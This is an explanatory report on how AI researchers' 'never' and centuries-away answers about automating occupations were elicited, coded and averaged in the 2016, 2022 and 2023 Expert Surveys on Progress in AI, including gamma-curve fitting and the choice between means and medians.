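# "Never" and far-off answers about automating occupations in the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI (2016, 2022, 2023)

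## The three surveys and their questions about occupations

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks artificial intelligence researchers to estimate when machines will reach various levels of ability. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Many of the questions are about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A separate set is about occupations, starting with truck drivers and ending with every human occupation. Most respondents answered with numbers, but some wrote "never" or gave dates centuries away, which makes it hard to summarise the answers as a single expected year.

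### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They targeted everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 authors, of whom 352 responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016.

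Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the second wave in the summer of 2022. They chose researchers who had published in 2021 at the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS), but another team was planning to survey the same people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the two teams divided the names at random, so ESPAI went to only one half.

The third wave, in October 2023, was far larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the two later waves, lists six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each participant $50 or an equivalent reward. The total of 2,778 respondents includes anyone who answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts' *2023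 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Wave | Where the names came from | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Answers about all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 97 |
| 2022 | Two conferences, 2021 (random half) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 202 |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 774 |

The last column is much smaller than the column of respondents because most people who took the survey never saw the questions about occupations. To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave each participant a random selection of topics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they set the size of each group by the importance of the question and the value of a larger sample. In all three waves, the number of answers about all occupations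 was between 27 and 28 percent of the number of respondents. The 97 for 2016 includes every response, while the later two figures include only the valid responses left after cleaning. In 2022, people who had taken part in 2016, or in a related 2019 survey, received the same questions as before instead of a new random selection.

Response rates were 15 to 21 percent, so people who responded may differ from those who did not. For 2023, Grace and colleagues compared samples of both groups. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most of these traits showed no significant link with people's forecasts, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison could not detect differences of opinion unrelated to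 publicly available information. The switch from two venues to six seems to have mattered little. Authors from the old and new venues differed by less than half a year on each of the four named occupations, and by about six years on the automation of all occupations, which the combined forecast put 93 years away.

In 2023, only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match humans across the board. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, and they spent a median of about 16 minutes on a questionnaire that covered much besides jobs. A "never" may therefore be a settled conviction or a quick reply to an odd question.

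### What counts as automatable

The survey defines an occupation as *fully automatable* once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people do. This standard is stricter than everyday talk of robots taking jobs. Software that lets one radiologist do the work of five would not meet it, because software that still needs a person is not "unaided". A machine that can do the job only at greater expense than a person would not meet it either.

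Two instructions follow. The first is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents should therefore disregard any belief that the law will forbid driverless trucks for decades, or that hospitals will be slow to buy surgical robots. The second is to ignore aspects of an occupation in which being human is itself the advantage. Its example is acceptance as a jury member, since a court might still want a person however well a machine weighed the evidence. Respondents should exclude only these aspects, not the whole occupation. A respondent who thinks of the clergy has to set aside whatever believers value in a human priest and judge the rest of the job, and the instruction doesn't specify how much that leaves.

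From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought some respondents might have taken the automation of all occupations to mean actual adoption, despite the instructions. If so, some very late dates reflect respondents' views about institutions and customers and have little to do with what machines could be made to do.

*Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is the point at which all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. A single occupation can delay FAOL, so a respondent may expect 99 percent of occupations to be fully automatable by 2050 and still put FAOL in the twenty-third century.

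Most participants (1,714 in 2023) answered a different question, about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues adapted HLMI from an earlier survey, whose definition required only a machine that could carry out most professions about as well as a typical human, and they deliberately made the standard more demanding. The HLMI questions included the same two instructions about feasibility and human advantage, plus a third, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The questions about occupations did not include this third instruction, so respondents could allow for war, collapse or a halt to research.

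In every wave, respondents placed full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If occupations are made of tasks, however, FAOL cannot logically come after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

### The order of the questions

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "fully automatable" and then presents a grid with a row each for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Each row has three cells to fill in. AI researcher is the respondents' own profession.

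The respondent must then name an existing occupation that they expect to be "among the final ones to be fully automatable". After the same reminder about feasibility, they give three numbers about that occupation. The definition of FAOL appears only after these questions, with a request for three more numbers. By this point, a respondent who has answered every question has given one job title and eighteen numbers. The block ends with two optional boxes, one for comments on how the respondent interpreted the questions and one for the considerations behind the answers.

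This order matters for the final answer. FAOL cannot precede the automation of any single occupation, so a consistent respondent who has just given 200 years for, say, theatre directors must give at least 200 years for FAOL. People who answered about HLMI did not first have to think of the hardest job to automate.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Half of the participants received every question about timing in the *fixed-probabilities framing*. They read a probability and supplied a number of years: how long until there is a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that machines can do the job? The other half received the *fixed-years framing*, in which they read a number of years and supplied a probability: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? Nobody switched between the two. (The 2017 paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.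 For HLMI the last date was 40 years instead of 50, through a slip in 2016 that the later waves kept for the sake of comparison.)

In both versions, respondents give three points on the same curve, which shows how the probability that an event has happened rises over time. The example below shows how an imaginary respondent with consistent opinions could have filled in either form. The years for the named occupations are close to the median answers that AI Impacts published for 2016, and everything else is invented.

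| Occupation | Years until a 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 90%, 99% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 10%, 30%, 90% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 15, 25 | 30%, 70%, 99% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 2%, 7%, 50% |
| Theatre director (the respondent's own choice) | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| All occupations | 60, 150, "never" | 0%, 1%, 8% |

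The two sets of answers carry nearly the same information for the surgeon, but not for FAOL in the bottom row. This respondent thinks FAOL will more likely than not happen eventually, but doubts that the chance will ever reach 90 percent. The respondent can express that doubt in the fixed-probabilities framing, with a word in the third field, but not in the second framing, which has no question about anything beyond 50 years. In the second framing, a colleague who is certain that FAOL will never happen would enter 0%, 0% and 0%, and so would another who confidently expects it in 300 years. Only the fixed-probabilities framing lets these two colleagues give different answers.

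About half of the people who answered could therefore write "never". Halving the totals for FAOL gives roughly 50 people in 2016, 100 in 2022 and 390 in 2023. These are estimates based on the even split between framings, not published counts.

Respondents' answers depended on how the question was framed. In 2016 the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave 30 years for a 50 percent chance of automating surgeons. The median answer in the fixed-years group was 20 percent at 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until year 50. The gap was wider for AI researchers. The fixed-probabilities group gave 50 years for a 50 percent chance, while the fixed-years group gave only a 10 percent chance within 50 years. The fixed-years framing produced later forecasts in all three waves. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research about which version gives more accurate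 predictions, so they averaged the two. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but it means the published date for an occupation falls between noticeably different answers to what is logically one question.

### No place for "never"

The 2022 form makes no provision for respondents who think an occupation will always need people. The fixed-probabilities version has blank fields for numbers of years, with no "never" box, no "more than 100 years" option and no note on what to write if the chance will not reach 90 percent. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a question about the causes of AI progress includes an example of how to answer (respondents who believe progress would have been 20 percent less should write "20"), but the questions about occupations do not.

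The 2016 survey appears to have asked about occupations in the same way. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has identical wording for the occupations, in the same order and in both framings, and also shows no "never" option. This evidence is slightly weaker because AI Impacts warns that the printout is formatted differently from what respondents saw and lacks parts of the logic that assigned the questions. But the export probably didn't drop an answer option, since it kept the multiple-choice options of other questions.

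Respondents who wanted to answer "never" therefore had to think of it themselves and type it into a space meant for a number. Grace and colleagues describe entries such as "never" and "infinity", which they kept in the analysis by converting them to very large numbers of years. They say people used these words to mean that a probability would not reach a particular value, or would reach it only infinitely far in the future. A "never" thus applies to one probability and not necessarily to the whole forecast. A respondent could consistently write 60 years for a 10 percent chance and "never" for 90 percent. Since the block did not tell people to assume that science continues undisturbed, someone who saw a 15 percent risk of civilisation collapsing first would have had good reason to answer this way, even with complete faith in the technology.

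One respondent might enter 1,000 or 1,000,000 years to mean roughly what another meant by "never". Numerical answers of more than 100 years ("distant dates") therefore include both genuine long-range estimates and numbers that mean roughly "never", and the survey form provides no way to tell them apart.

Participants in 2023 could also leave any question but one blank. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Participants most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about their own job, AI researcher, which 90.3 percent answered. The data don't show why people skipped it. Some may have doubted that the job would ever be automatable, and others may have had no idea when it would be.

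## How many respondents answered "never"

Very few people wrote "never" in 2023. The published papers don't count these answers, but the average answers imply that at most about 1 percent of the people who gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) wrote "never", even when asked when it would have a 90 percent chance of happening. Dates centuries away were much more common. In some surveys that printed "never" as an option, a sixth or more of respondents chose it, so it is unclear how much omitting the option affected the 2023 result.

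### What "never" means in each field

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the meaning of "never" depends on which probability it is written beside. Beside 10%, it means that the chance of FAOL will always stay below 10 percent. This nearly rules FAOL out, though the respondent may still give it a 5 percent chance. Beside 50%, it means that FAOL will probably never happen. Beside 90%, it means only that the respondent doesn't expect the chance ever to reach 90 percent, so not everyone who writes it there thinks some jobs will always need people.

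If the chance never reaches 10 percent, it never reaches 50 or 90 percent either. A consistent respondent who writes "never" in the first field therefore also writes it in the other two, and the number of "never" answers should rise from the first field to the last.

In the fixed-years framing, the closest answer to "never" is a 0 percent chance within 50 years, which is weaker because it doesn't rule out later dates. Some zeros are probably also rounded. A respondent who thought the chance was one in a thousand may well have typed 0, even though the form accepted fractions (AI Impacts reports that the median 2016 answer for FAOL within 20 years was 0.01 percent).

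### How the analysts recorded the answers

For 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced "never", "infinity" and similar replies with 100,000,000 years. Their 2025 article gives two different rules for 2022. One replaces these replies with the highest number of years that any other respondent gave. The other, in a passage that covers both waves, replaces them with 100,000,000.

The two rules could produce very different data. If the largest number anyone typed in 2022 was 10,000 years, the first rule would change every "never" to 10,000, and nobody could later tell those answers from the one that was typed as 10,000. Neither passage covers 2016.

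The cleaning also changed some distant dates. Grace and colleagues treated any entry between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey. This was sensible for a respondent in 2023 who typed 2033 and meant ten years. But it would have changed an answer of 2,500 years to 477 and an answer of 2,050 years to 27, though probably few people meant such numbers literally.

The team kept replies in words only if their meaning was clear. Across all the questions about timing, it removed 95 of 17,793 answers in 2023 and 15 of 5,218 in 2022 because they contained no numeric year. It would presumably have removed a reply such as "not for a very long time".

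### A limit for 2023

Because "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, the average answer can be used to estimate how many people wrote it. If 99 people answer 50 years and one writes "never", the average is slightly over 1,000,000 years, almost all of it from that one person. No answer can be negative, so the average must be at least the share of "never" answers multiplied by 100,000,000. Dividing the average by 100,000,000 therefore gives the largest possible share of "never" answers.

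The averages come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 wave that AI Impacts published. It lists the answers separately for FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and for each of the two framings.

Converting the shares into numbers of people requires the size of each group. For HLMI, 875 people answered in the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 in the other framing. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues give only the combined total of 774. If those people were split in the same proportion as for HLMI, about 395 were in the fixed-probabilities group.

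| Question | Average answer (years) | Largest possible share of "never" | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, 10% chance | 508,000 | 0.5% | 2 of 395 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 784,000 | 0.8% | 3 of 395 |
| FAOL, 90% chance | 1,010,000 | 1.0% | 4 of 395 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 41 | effectively zero | 0 of 875 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 1,310 | effectively zero | 0 of 875 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 457,000 | 0.5% | 4 of 875 |

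The last two columns are calculated from Adamczewski's averages and are not published results. They assume that the averages include "never" as 100,000,000 years. If the averages left out "never" answers, they would set no limit on how many there were. The last row is good evidence that the averages include them, because four answers of 100,000,000 years among 875 people would give an average of 457,143, and the published figure is 457,000. Four is therefore probably the actual number for HLMI as well as the maximum.

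The figures for FAOL fit nearly as well. Three "never" answers among 395 people would give an average of 759,000 years, somewhat below the published 784,000 for a 50 percent chance. Two would give about 506,000, and four about 1,013,000. One more person who typed about ten million years, which is hard to read as a literal forecast, would make up the difference between 759,000 and 784,000.

FAOL can't come before the automation of any single occupation, so among consistent respondents, no named occupation can have more "never" answers than FAOL. But some respondents were probably inconsistent. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the occupation that respondents themselves chose as one of the last, but only 90 years for all occupations together. Two to four people is therefore a reasonable rough limit for surgeons or AI researchers in 2023, but not a strict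 maximum.

The same calculation can't be done for 2022 because the rules for that wave conflict. A direct count would be better, and it might be possible with the survey data and code that the GitHub user tadamcz has published in *espai*.

### Blanks that may have meant "never"

Some respondents may have meant "never" without affecting these averages. Grace and colleagues removed incomplete answers, 568 in 2023, or 3.2 percent of all answers about timing. This would have excluded the answer of a respondent who typed 60 years for a 10 percent chance and 150 for an even chance, then left the last field empty because the chance would never reach 90 percent. It would also have excluded the answer of someone who wrote "never" in the first field and saw no need to repeat it. If incomplete answers were as common for FAOL as for the other questions, there were about a dozen in the fixed-probabilities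 group, three times the largest possible number of recorded "never" answers. Most of them may have had nothing to do with "never".

Respondents could also skip a question. The most skipped question was the one about AI researchers, which 9.7 percent of the fixed-probabilities group left blank, or around 40 people if the group was about the same size as for FAOL. At the average skip rate, about 15 people would have left it blank, so the other 25 or so blanks need another explanation.

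The skip rate also limits how large the share of "never" answers for FAOL could be. Fewer than 9.7 percent can have skipped the question, so the share would stay below about 11 percent even if everyone who skipped it meant "never". That is an extreme assumption, and the calculation still leaves out incomplete answers.

### Distant dates

Answers of 100 years or more were far more common than "never". Adamczewski gives the median and the 85th percentile, which at least 15 percent of respondents matched or exceeded.

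| Chance | FAOL, median (years) | FAOL, 85th percentile | HLMI, median (years) | HLMI, 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 70 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 500 | 50 | 100 |

At least 15 percent of the fixed-probabilities group, or about 60 people, said an even chance of FAOL was 200 or more years away. At most three wrote "never" in the same field. For a 90 percent chance, at least 15 percent gave 500 years or more. Counting only the "never" answers would therefore miss most of the strong scepticism, which respondents expressed as distant dates.

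In the fixed-years group, a similar minority of at least 15 percent (again nearly 60 people) gave FAOL a 0 percent chance within 50 years. The median answer was 10 percent. This agrees fairly well with the other group, whose median respondent expected a 10 percent chance after 40 years.

Far fewer people gave distant dates for HLMI. No more than 15 percent put a 90 percent chance of it more than a century away, although HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL. The organisers assigned people to the two questions at random, so the FAOL group is unlikely to have contained many more sceptics. Most of the difference must have come from the question itself or from the questions about particular jobs that preceded it. That makes it harder to treat an answer of 500 years as a firm belief that the person would have expressed under any wording.

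Distant dates were even more common in 2016. The median answer for a 90 percent chance of FAOL was 200 years, twice the 2023 figure, so at least half of the roughly 50 people who answered gave 200 years or more.

Some of these distant dates may stand for "never", and other surveys give some idea of what happens when respondents can choose it directly.

### Surveys that offered "never" as an option

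The closest comparison is a survey of four groups that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of 549 people responded. For each of the same three probabilities, respondents selected a year up to 5000 or ticked a box for "never". Two people ticked it at 10 percent, seven at 50 percent and 28 at 90 percent, or 1.2, 4.1 and 16.5 percent of the sample. This rise is expected, because anyone who thinks the probability will never reach 10 percent should also think it will never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median date of 2075 for a 90 percent chance describes only the people who gave a date.

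Their question resembles ESPAI's question about HLMI, and both tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. At their rates, about 36 of ESPAI's 875 respondents would have answered "never" at 50 percent and 144 at 90 percent, but the derived numbers are zero and four.

The difference in wording can't explain this gap. ESPAI's organisers took their definition of HLMI from this survey and made it more demanding, which should have led more respondents to answer "never" rather than fewer.

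The wording of a question can change the share of "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom also report votes on multiple-choice questions at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. When asked for the earliest date that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41 percent of 123 voters chose "never". On the same day, only 14 percent of 110 voters said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

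MIT's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* (2017) shows a similar spread across unrelated predictions. Of 140 responses, five were "later/never" for self-driving vehicles covering half of all highway miles, 17 for a robot beating a ranked tennis player, and 40 for computers using most of the energy in the United States. That category combines "never" with late dates, so the counts are weak evidence of how many respondents meant "never".

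Respondents also deny more readily that HLMI will happen when a question doesn't ask for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked separately which research approaches might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8 percent of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant this literally should also have ticked "never" for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, but only two people did. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough. Even so, the contrast suggests that we should be cautious about high "never" figures from polls that don't ask for a probability.

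One such poll is Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 25 percent of the poll's 80 respondents answered "never" when asked about superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, and the longest option besides "never" was "more than 25 years". But the respondents were eminent AI researchers, so "never" answers weren't confined to philosophers.

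The printed box probably doesn't account for all of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI. In ESPAI, at most 15 percent of respondents put a 90 percent chance of HLMI more than 100 years away, including the four who apparently wrote "never". Even if all of them had ticked a "never" box, the share would have been slightly below the 16.5 percent in Müller and Bostrom's survey. To match it, some people who left the question blank or expected HLMI within a century would also have had to tick the box. The box may well explain a large part of the gap, since typing "never" into a field for numbers takes more initiative than ticking a box.

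The samples differed too. Of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, a group the two organisers describe as often critical of claims about easy progress. Another 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to building it. The published "never" figures combine all the groups. The philosophy group could have supplied all 28 "never" answers at 90 percent, but only if about two thirds of its members had answered "never". The surveys were also a decade apart, and some opinions must have changed in that time.

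Walsh's own survey, from early 2017, is closer to ESPAI in date and sample. It included 200 authors from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and 101 robotics experts. They answered Müller and Bostrom's question by choosing one of six dates from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never". Walsh plots the share who answered "never" for each probability but doesn't give the numbers. The medians for a 90 percent chance were 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the robotics experts, so more than half of each group must have chosen "after 2100" or "never".

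The 2016 wave of ESPAI, less than a year earlier, had a median of 100 years, or about 2116, for the same probability of HLMI. The median date was therefore almost the same with a "never" option as without one, even though ESPAI defined HLMI more strictly. This suggests that the option has little effect on the medians, but it can't show how many sceptical respondents would have chosen "never" if ESPAI had offered it. To find out, a survey would have to give the option to a random half of its respondents, and none of these surveys did.

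## How "never" and distant dates affect the published forecast

The few "never" answers barely change the published date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which was 2116 in the 2023 wave. Distant dates matter more because they are common. They delay the year in which the forecast reaches 50 percent, and they delay the 80 percent year by centuries. Both results arise because the analysts turned each person's three answers into a curve and then averaged the curves.

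### From three answers to one forecast

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, a method they described in their 2017 paper and kept for the later waves. A gamma distribution is a curve with two adjustable numbers. The *shape* determines whether the probability starts rising at once or stays low for a while first, and the *scale* stretches or compresses the curve in time.

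If F(t) is the probability that a curve gives after t years, the best fit is the curve with the smallest value of

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the respondent's three years and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that go with them. This is the method of least squares.

The analysts then averaged all respondents' curves at each year. The published date of 2116 is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, not an average of the dates respondents gave.

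Every gamma curve starts at 0 and climbs towards 100 percent. No choice of shape and scale makes it level off at, say, 90 percent, so the method can't represent any chance that FAOL never happens.

### What happens to a "never"

Suppose a respondent answers 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 200 years for 50 percent and "never" for 90 percent. For 2023, the analysts treat "never" as 100,000,000 years. A gamma curve that passes exactly through the first two points reaches 90 percent after about 525 years and 99 percent after about 950, and it is practically at 100 percent by year 100,000,000.

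The curve therefore misses the third point by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum of squared errors. A curve closer to the third point would miss the first two by much more, making the sum larger. The respondent left at least a 10 percent chance that FAOL never happens, but the fitted curve puts nearly all of that probability within the next thousand years.

Coding "never" as 10,000 years would give the same curve, because the curve is already practically at 100 percent by then. For the same reason, the conflict between the two published rules for 2022 probably makes little difference.

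A "never" beside a lower probability has more effect on the curve, as these invented respondents show.

| Answers for 10%, 50% and 90% | Fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50 years, 200 years, "never" | 50% after 200 years, 99% after about 950 |
| 60 years, "never", "never" | 11% after 100 years, 15% after 1,000 |
| "never", "never", "never" | Near 0% for many thousands of years |

In the second row, the best-fitting curve passes through 10 percent at year 60 and 70 percent at year 100,000,000, halfway between the two probabilities that share that date. Coding "never" as 10,000 years would raise the probability at year 100 only from 11 to 12 percent. In the third row, many curves fit equally well, but any with an ordinary shape stays near zero well past the dates of practical interest.

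The 2023 averages imply that at most about four people wrote "never" for FAOL, or 0.5 percent of the 774 whose curves went into the forecast. Even if all four curves stayed at zero, the others would need to average only 50.3 percent for the overall average to reach 50. The forecast rose by about half a percentage point a year in the decades before it reached 50 percent, so the "never" answers probably delay that date by a year or two. This supports Grace and colleagues' remark that their analysis was "insensitive to the value of this upper bound".

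### Why distant dates matter more

If someone thinks it will take 500 years for the chance of FAOL to reach even 10 percent, their curve is near zero in 2116, much like the curve of someone who wrote "never". If a share s of the curves is near zero, the average reaches 50 percent only when the other curves average 50/(1 − s) percent.

| Share of curves near zero | Others' average needed for 50% overall | Others' average needed for 80% overall |
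|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 71.4% | Impossible |

With 20 percent of curves near zero, the average can't pass 80 percent until some of those curves rise, however confident everyone else is.

In a hypothetical group of 100 respondents, 80 expect a 10 percent chance after 40 years, a 50 percent chance after 70 and a 90 percent chance after 100, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group in 2023. The other 20 are sceptics who expect a 10 percent chance after 500 years and a 50 percent chance after 1,000. Without the sceptics, the average probability would reach 50 percent after 70 years and 90 percent after about a century. With them, it reaches 50 percent after about 78 years and 90 percent after 1,000. If the sceptics had answered "never" to all three questions, the average would still reach 50 percent after about 78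 years, but it would then rise to around 80 percent and stay there for many thousands of years.

The effect on the real 50 percent date could be larger than eight years. Actual respondents disagree far more than the 80 identical ones in the example, so their average rises more slowly and takes longer to make up the difference.

Members of the fixed-years group gave no probabilities for dates beyond 50 years, so their forecasts past that point come from the fitted gamma curve. In 2023 the group's median answers for FAOL were 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. A respondent who gave exactly those answers would get a curve that reaches 50 percent after about 150 years, or around 2173. That date depends heavily on the analysts' choice of the gamma family, because it falls about 100 years after the last date for which the respondent gave a probability.

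An answer of 0 percent at all three dates is even less informative. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits it almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50 percent after 200 years or 20,000. These curves have nearly the same squared error, so the fitted curve may depend on where the software stops searching. All-zero answers were far more common than "never" answers, so how they are handled could affect the published date much more.

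### Two camps

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows that respondents were more sharply divided about FAOL than they ever were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2040 and 2060, most of the fitted curves for FAOL are very low and a minority are high. In 2080 and 2100, they form one large cluster near 0 and another near 100 percent. An average of about 50 percent in the early twenty-second century therefore combines many people who are nearly sure that FAOL will have happened with many who are nearly sure that it won't have.

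The evidence for two camps is strongest for 2080, only seven years after the last date in the fixed-years question. For later centuries, half of the curves are extrapolations.

Adamczewski compared forecasts made with the original method to a new one that combines both questions and uses medians.

| Forecast for 2023 | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
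| HLMI, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL and HLMI combined, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50 percent date for FAOL is 2110, six years earlier than in the original paper, a small difference given how slowly the average rises. The average takes 59 years to go from 20 to 50 percent and another 733 to reach 80 percent, in 2843. A large minority of very late curves would produce this slow rise. The 2843 date mostly reflects how many researchers doubted that FAOL would come within a few centuries, and the shape of the curves that the analysts drew for them, so it should not be read as a date that the researchers collectively expect.

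### Do the poor fits matter?

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15 percent were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two points and was far off the third, which was always the 10 or 90 percent point. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance that the event would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

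Adamczewski blames squared errors, which treat a gap of five percentage points the same near 50 percent as near 99 percent, where it represents a much larger difference in belief. The suggested replacement, *log loss*, heavily penalises a curve for being almost certain when the respondent was not. The reanalysis also includes more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. For "never" answers, the effect is also small partly because each curve is one of 774, so restoring a missing 10 percentage points to one of them changes the average by only about 0.01 points.

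### Averages or medians

The choice between the average and the median matters far more. In each year, half of the curves are above the median forecast and half are below it. For all the questions that Adamczewski compared, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, which concentrates the forecast in a narrower range of years. For FAOL, it overtakes the average by 2200.

In the example of 100 respondents, the median is the curve that the 80 share, whether the 20 sceptics write 1,000 years or "never". The way "never" is coded therefore does not affect the median, but readers cannot tell from it that a fifth of the group disagrees.

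The median can also be unstable when opinion is divided. If 49 of 100 people are nearly certain that FAOL will happen by 2100 and 51 are nearly certain that it won't, the average is about 49 percent and the median is close to zero. If two of the 51 change their minds, the average rises to about 51 percent and the median jumps to almost 100 percent. This is a good reason to prefer the average for FAOL, where both camps are large.

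Adamczewski rates confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and calls the average of probabilities "a reasonable option" too. The median's advantage is convenience, because taking the middle probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year at each probability, which isn't true of averages. An average of the years would depend almost entirely on "never" and other enormous numbers.

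Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 10 percent, it gives 3.2 percent. If the first says 0.1 percent instead, it falls to 1.0 percent, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent. But a single forecaster who answers exactly zero makes the result zero, even if everyone else gives a high probability short of 100 percent. If some answer zero and others 100 percent, the result is undefined.

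The ordinary average gives roughly the same results as this method would if it counted every probability below 10 percent as 10 percent and every probability above 90 percent as 90 percent. Adamczewski considers this correction extreme because the survey explicitly asked about 10 and 90 percent. It is easier to defend if many respondents are overconfident. In a discussion of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, one commenter assumed that people who answered 100 percent were overconfident. Some who answered 0 may be as well.

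### One headline date or a range

Adamczewski also argues for combining FAOL and HLMI, because the two questions are nearly the same and readers will remember only one result. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six reported only the HLMI forecast, one reported both, and 13 reported neither. Readers were therefore less likely to hear about FAOL, which had most of the distant dates.

The combined forecast gives the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. It reaches 80 percent in 2103, while the original method's forecast for HLMI alone reaches it in 2110. Adding the much later FAOL answers can't have made the date earlier, and the new curves had little effect, so the difference must come from the switch to the median. Combining the questions gives the FAOL sceptics more influence, but using the median then removes much of it.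 Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions.

The proposal to show the range of answers is easier to accept, and it is the one Adamczewski is most confident in. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1 to 60 percent that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048, and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103. The original charts included a random selection of individual curves, but the shaded band around the average showed only how precisely the analysts had estimated that average. The band narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

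Some of the range comes from the wording of the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods lists inconsistency between different versions of a question among the survey's main limitations. A wide range therefore partly reflects how unsettled respondents' opinions are, as well as how much respondents disagree.

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the new analysis as an improvement, and it plans to use the code for future surveys. If it also adopts the median, it will have to recalculate the earlier forecasts before comparing them with new ones, because changing the method alone can move a date by centuries.

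*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still summarises the 2023 wave with single dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. It also describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

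## Forecasts for each occupation and how they changed

In both 2016 and 2023, researchers who put full automation of labor (FAOL) in the twenty-second century expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople within about 15 years, surgeons some decades later and AI researchers later still. Between 2022 and 2023, most of these forecasts moved closer, by more than twenty years for AI researchers, but the forecast for truck drivers stayed about the same.

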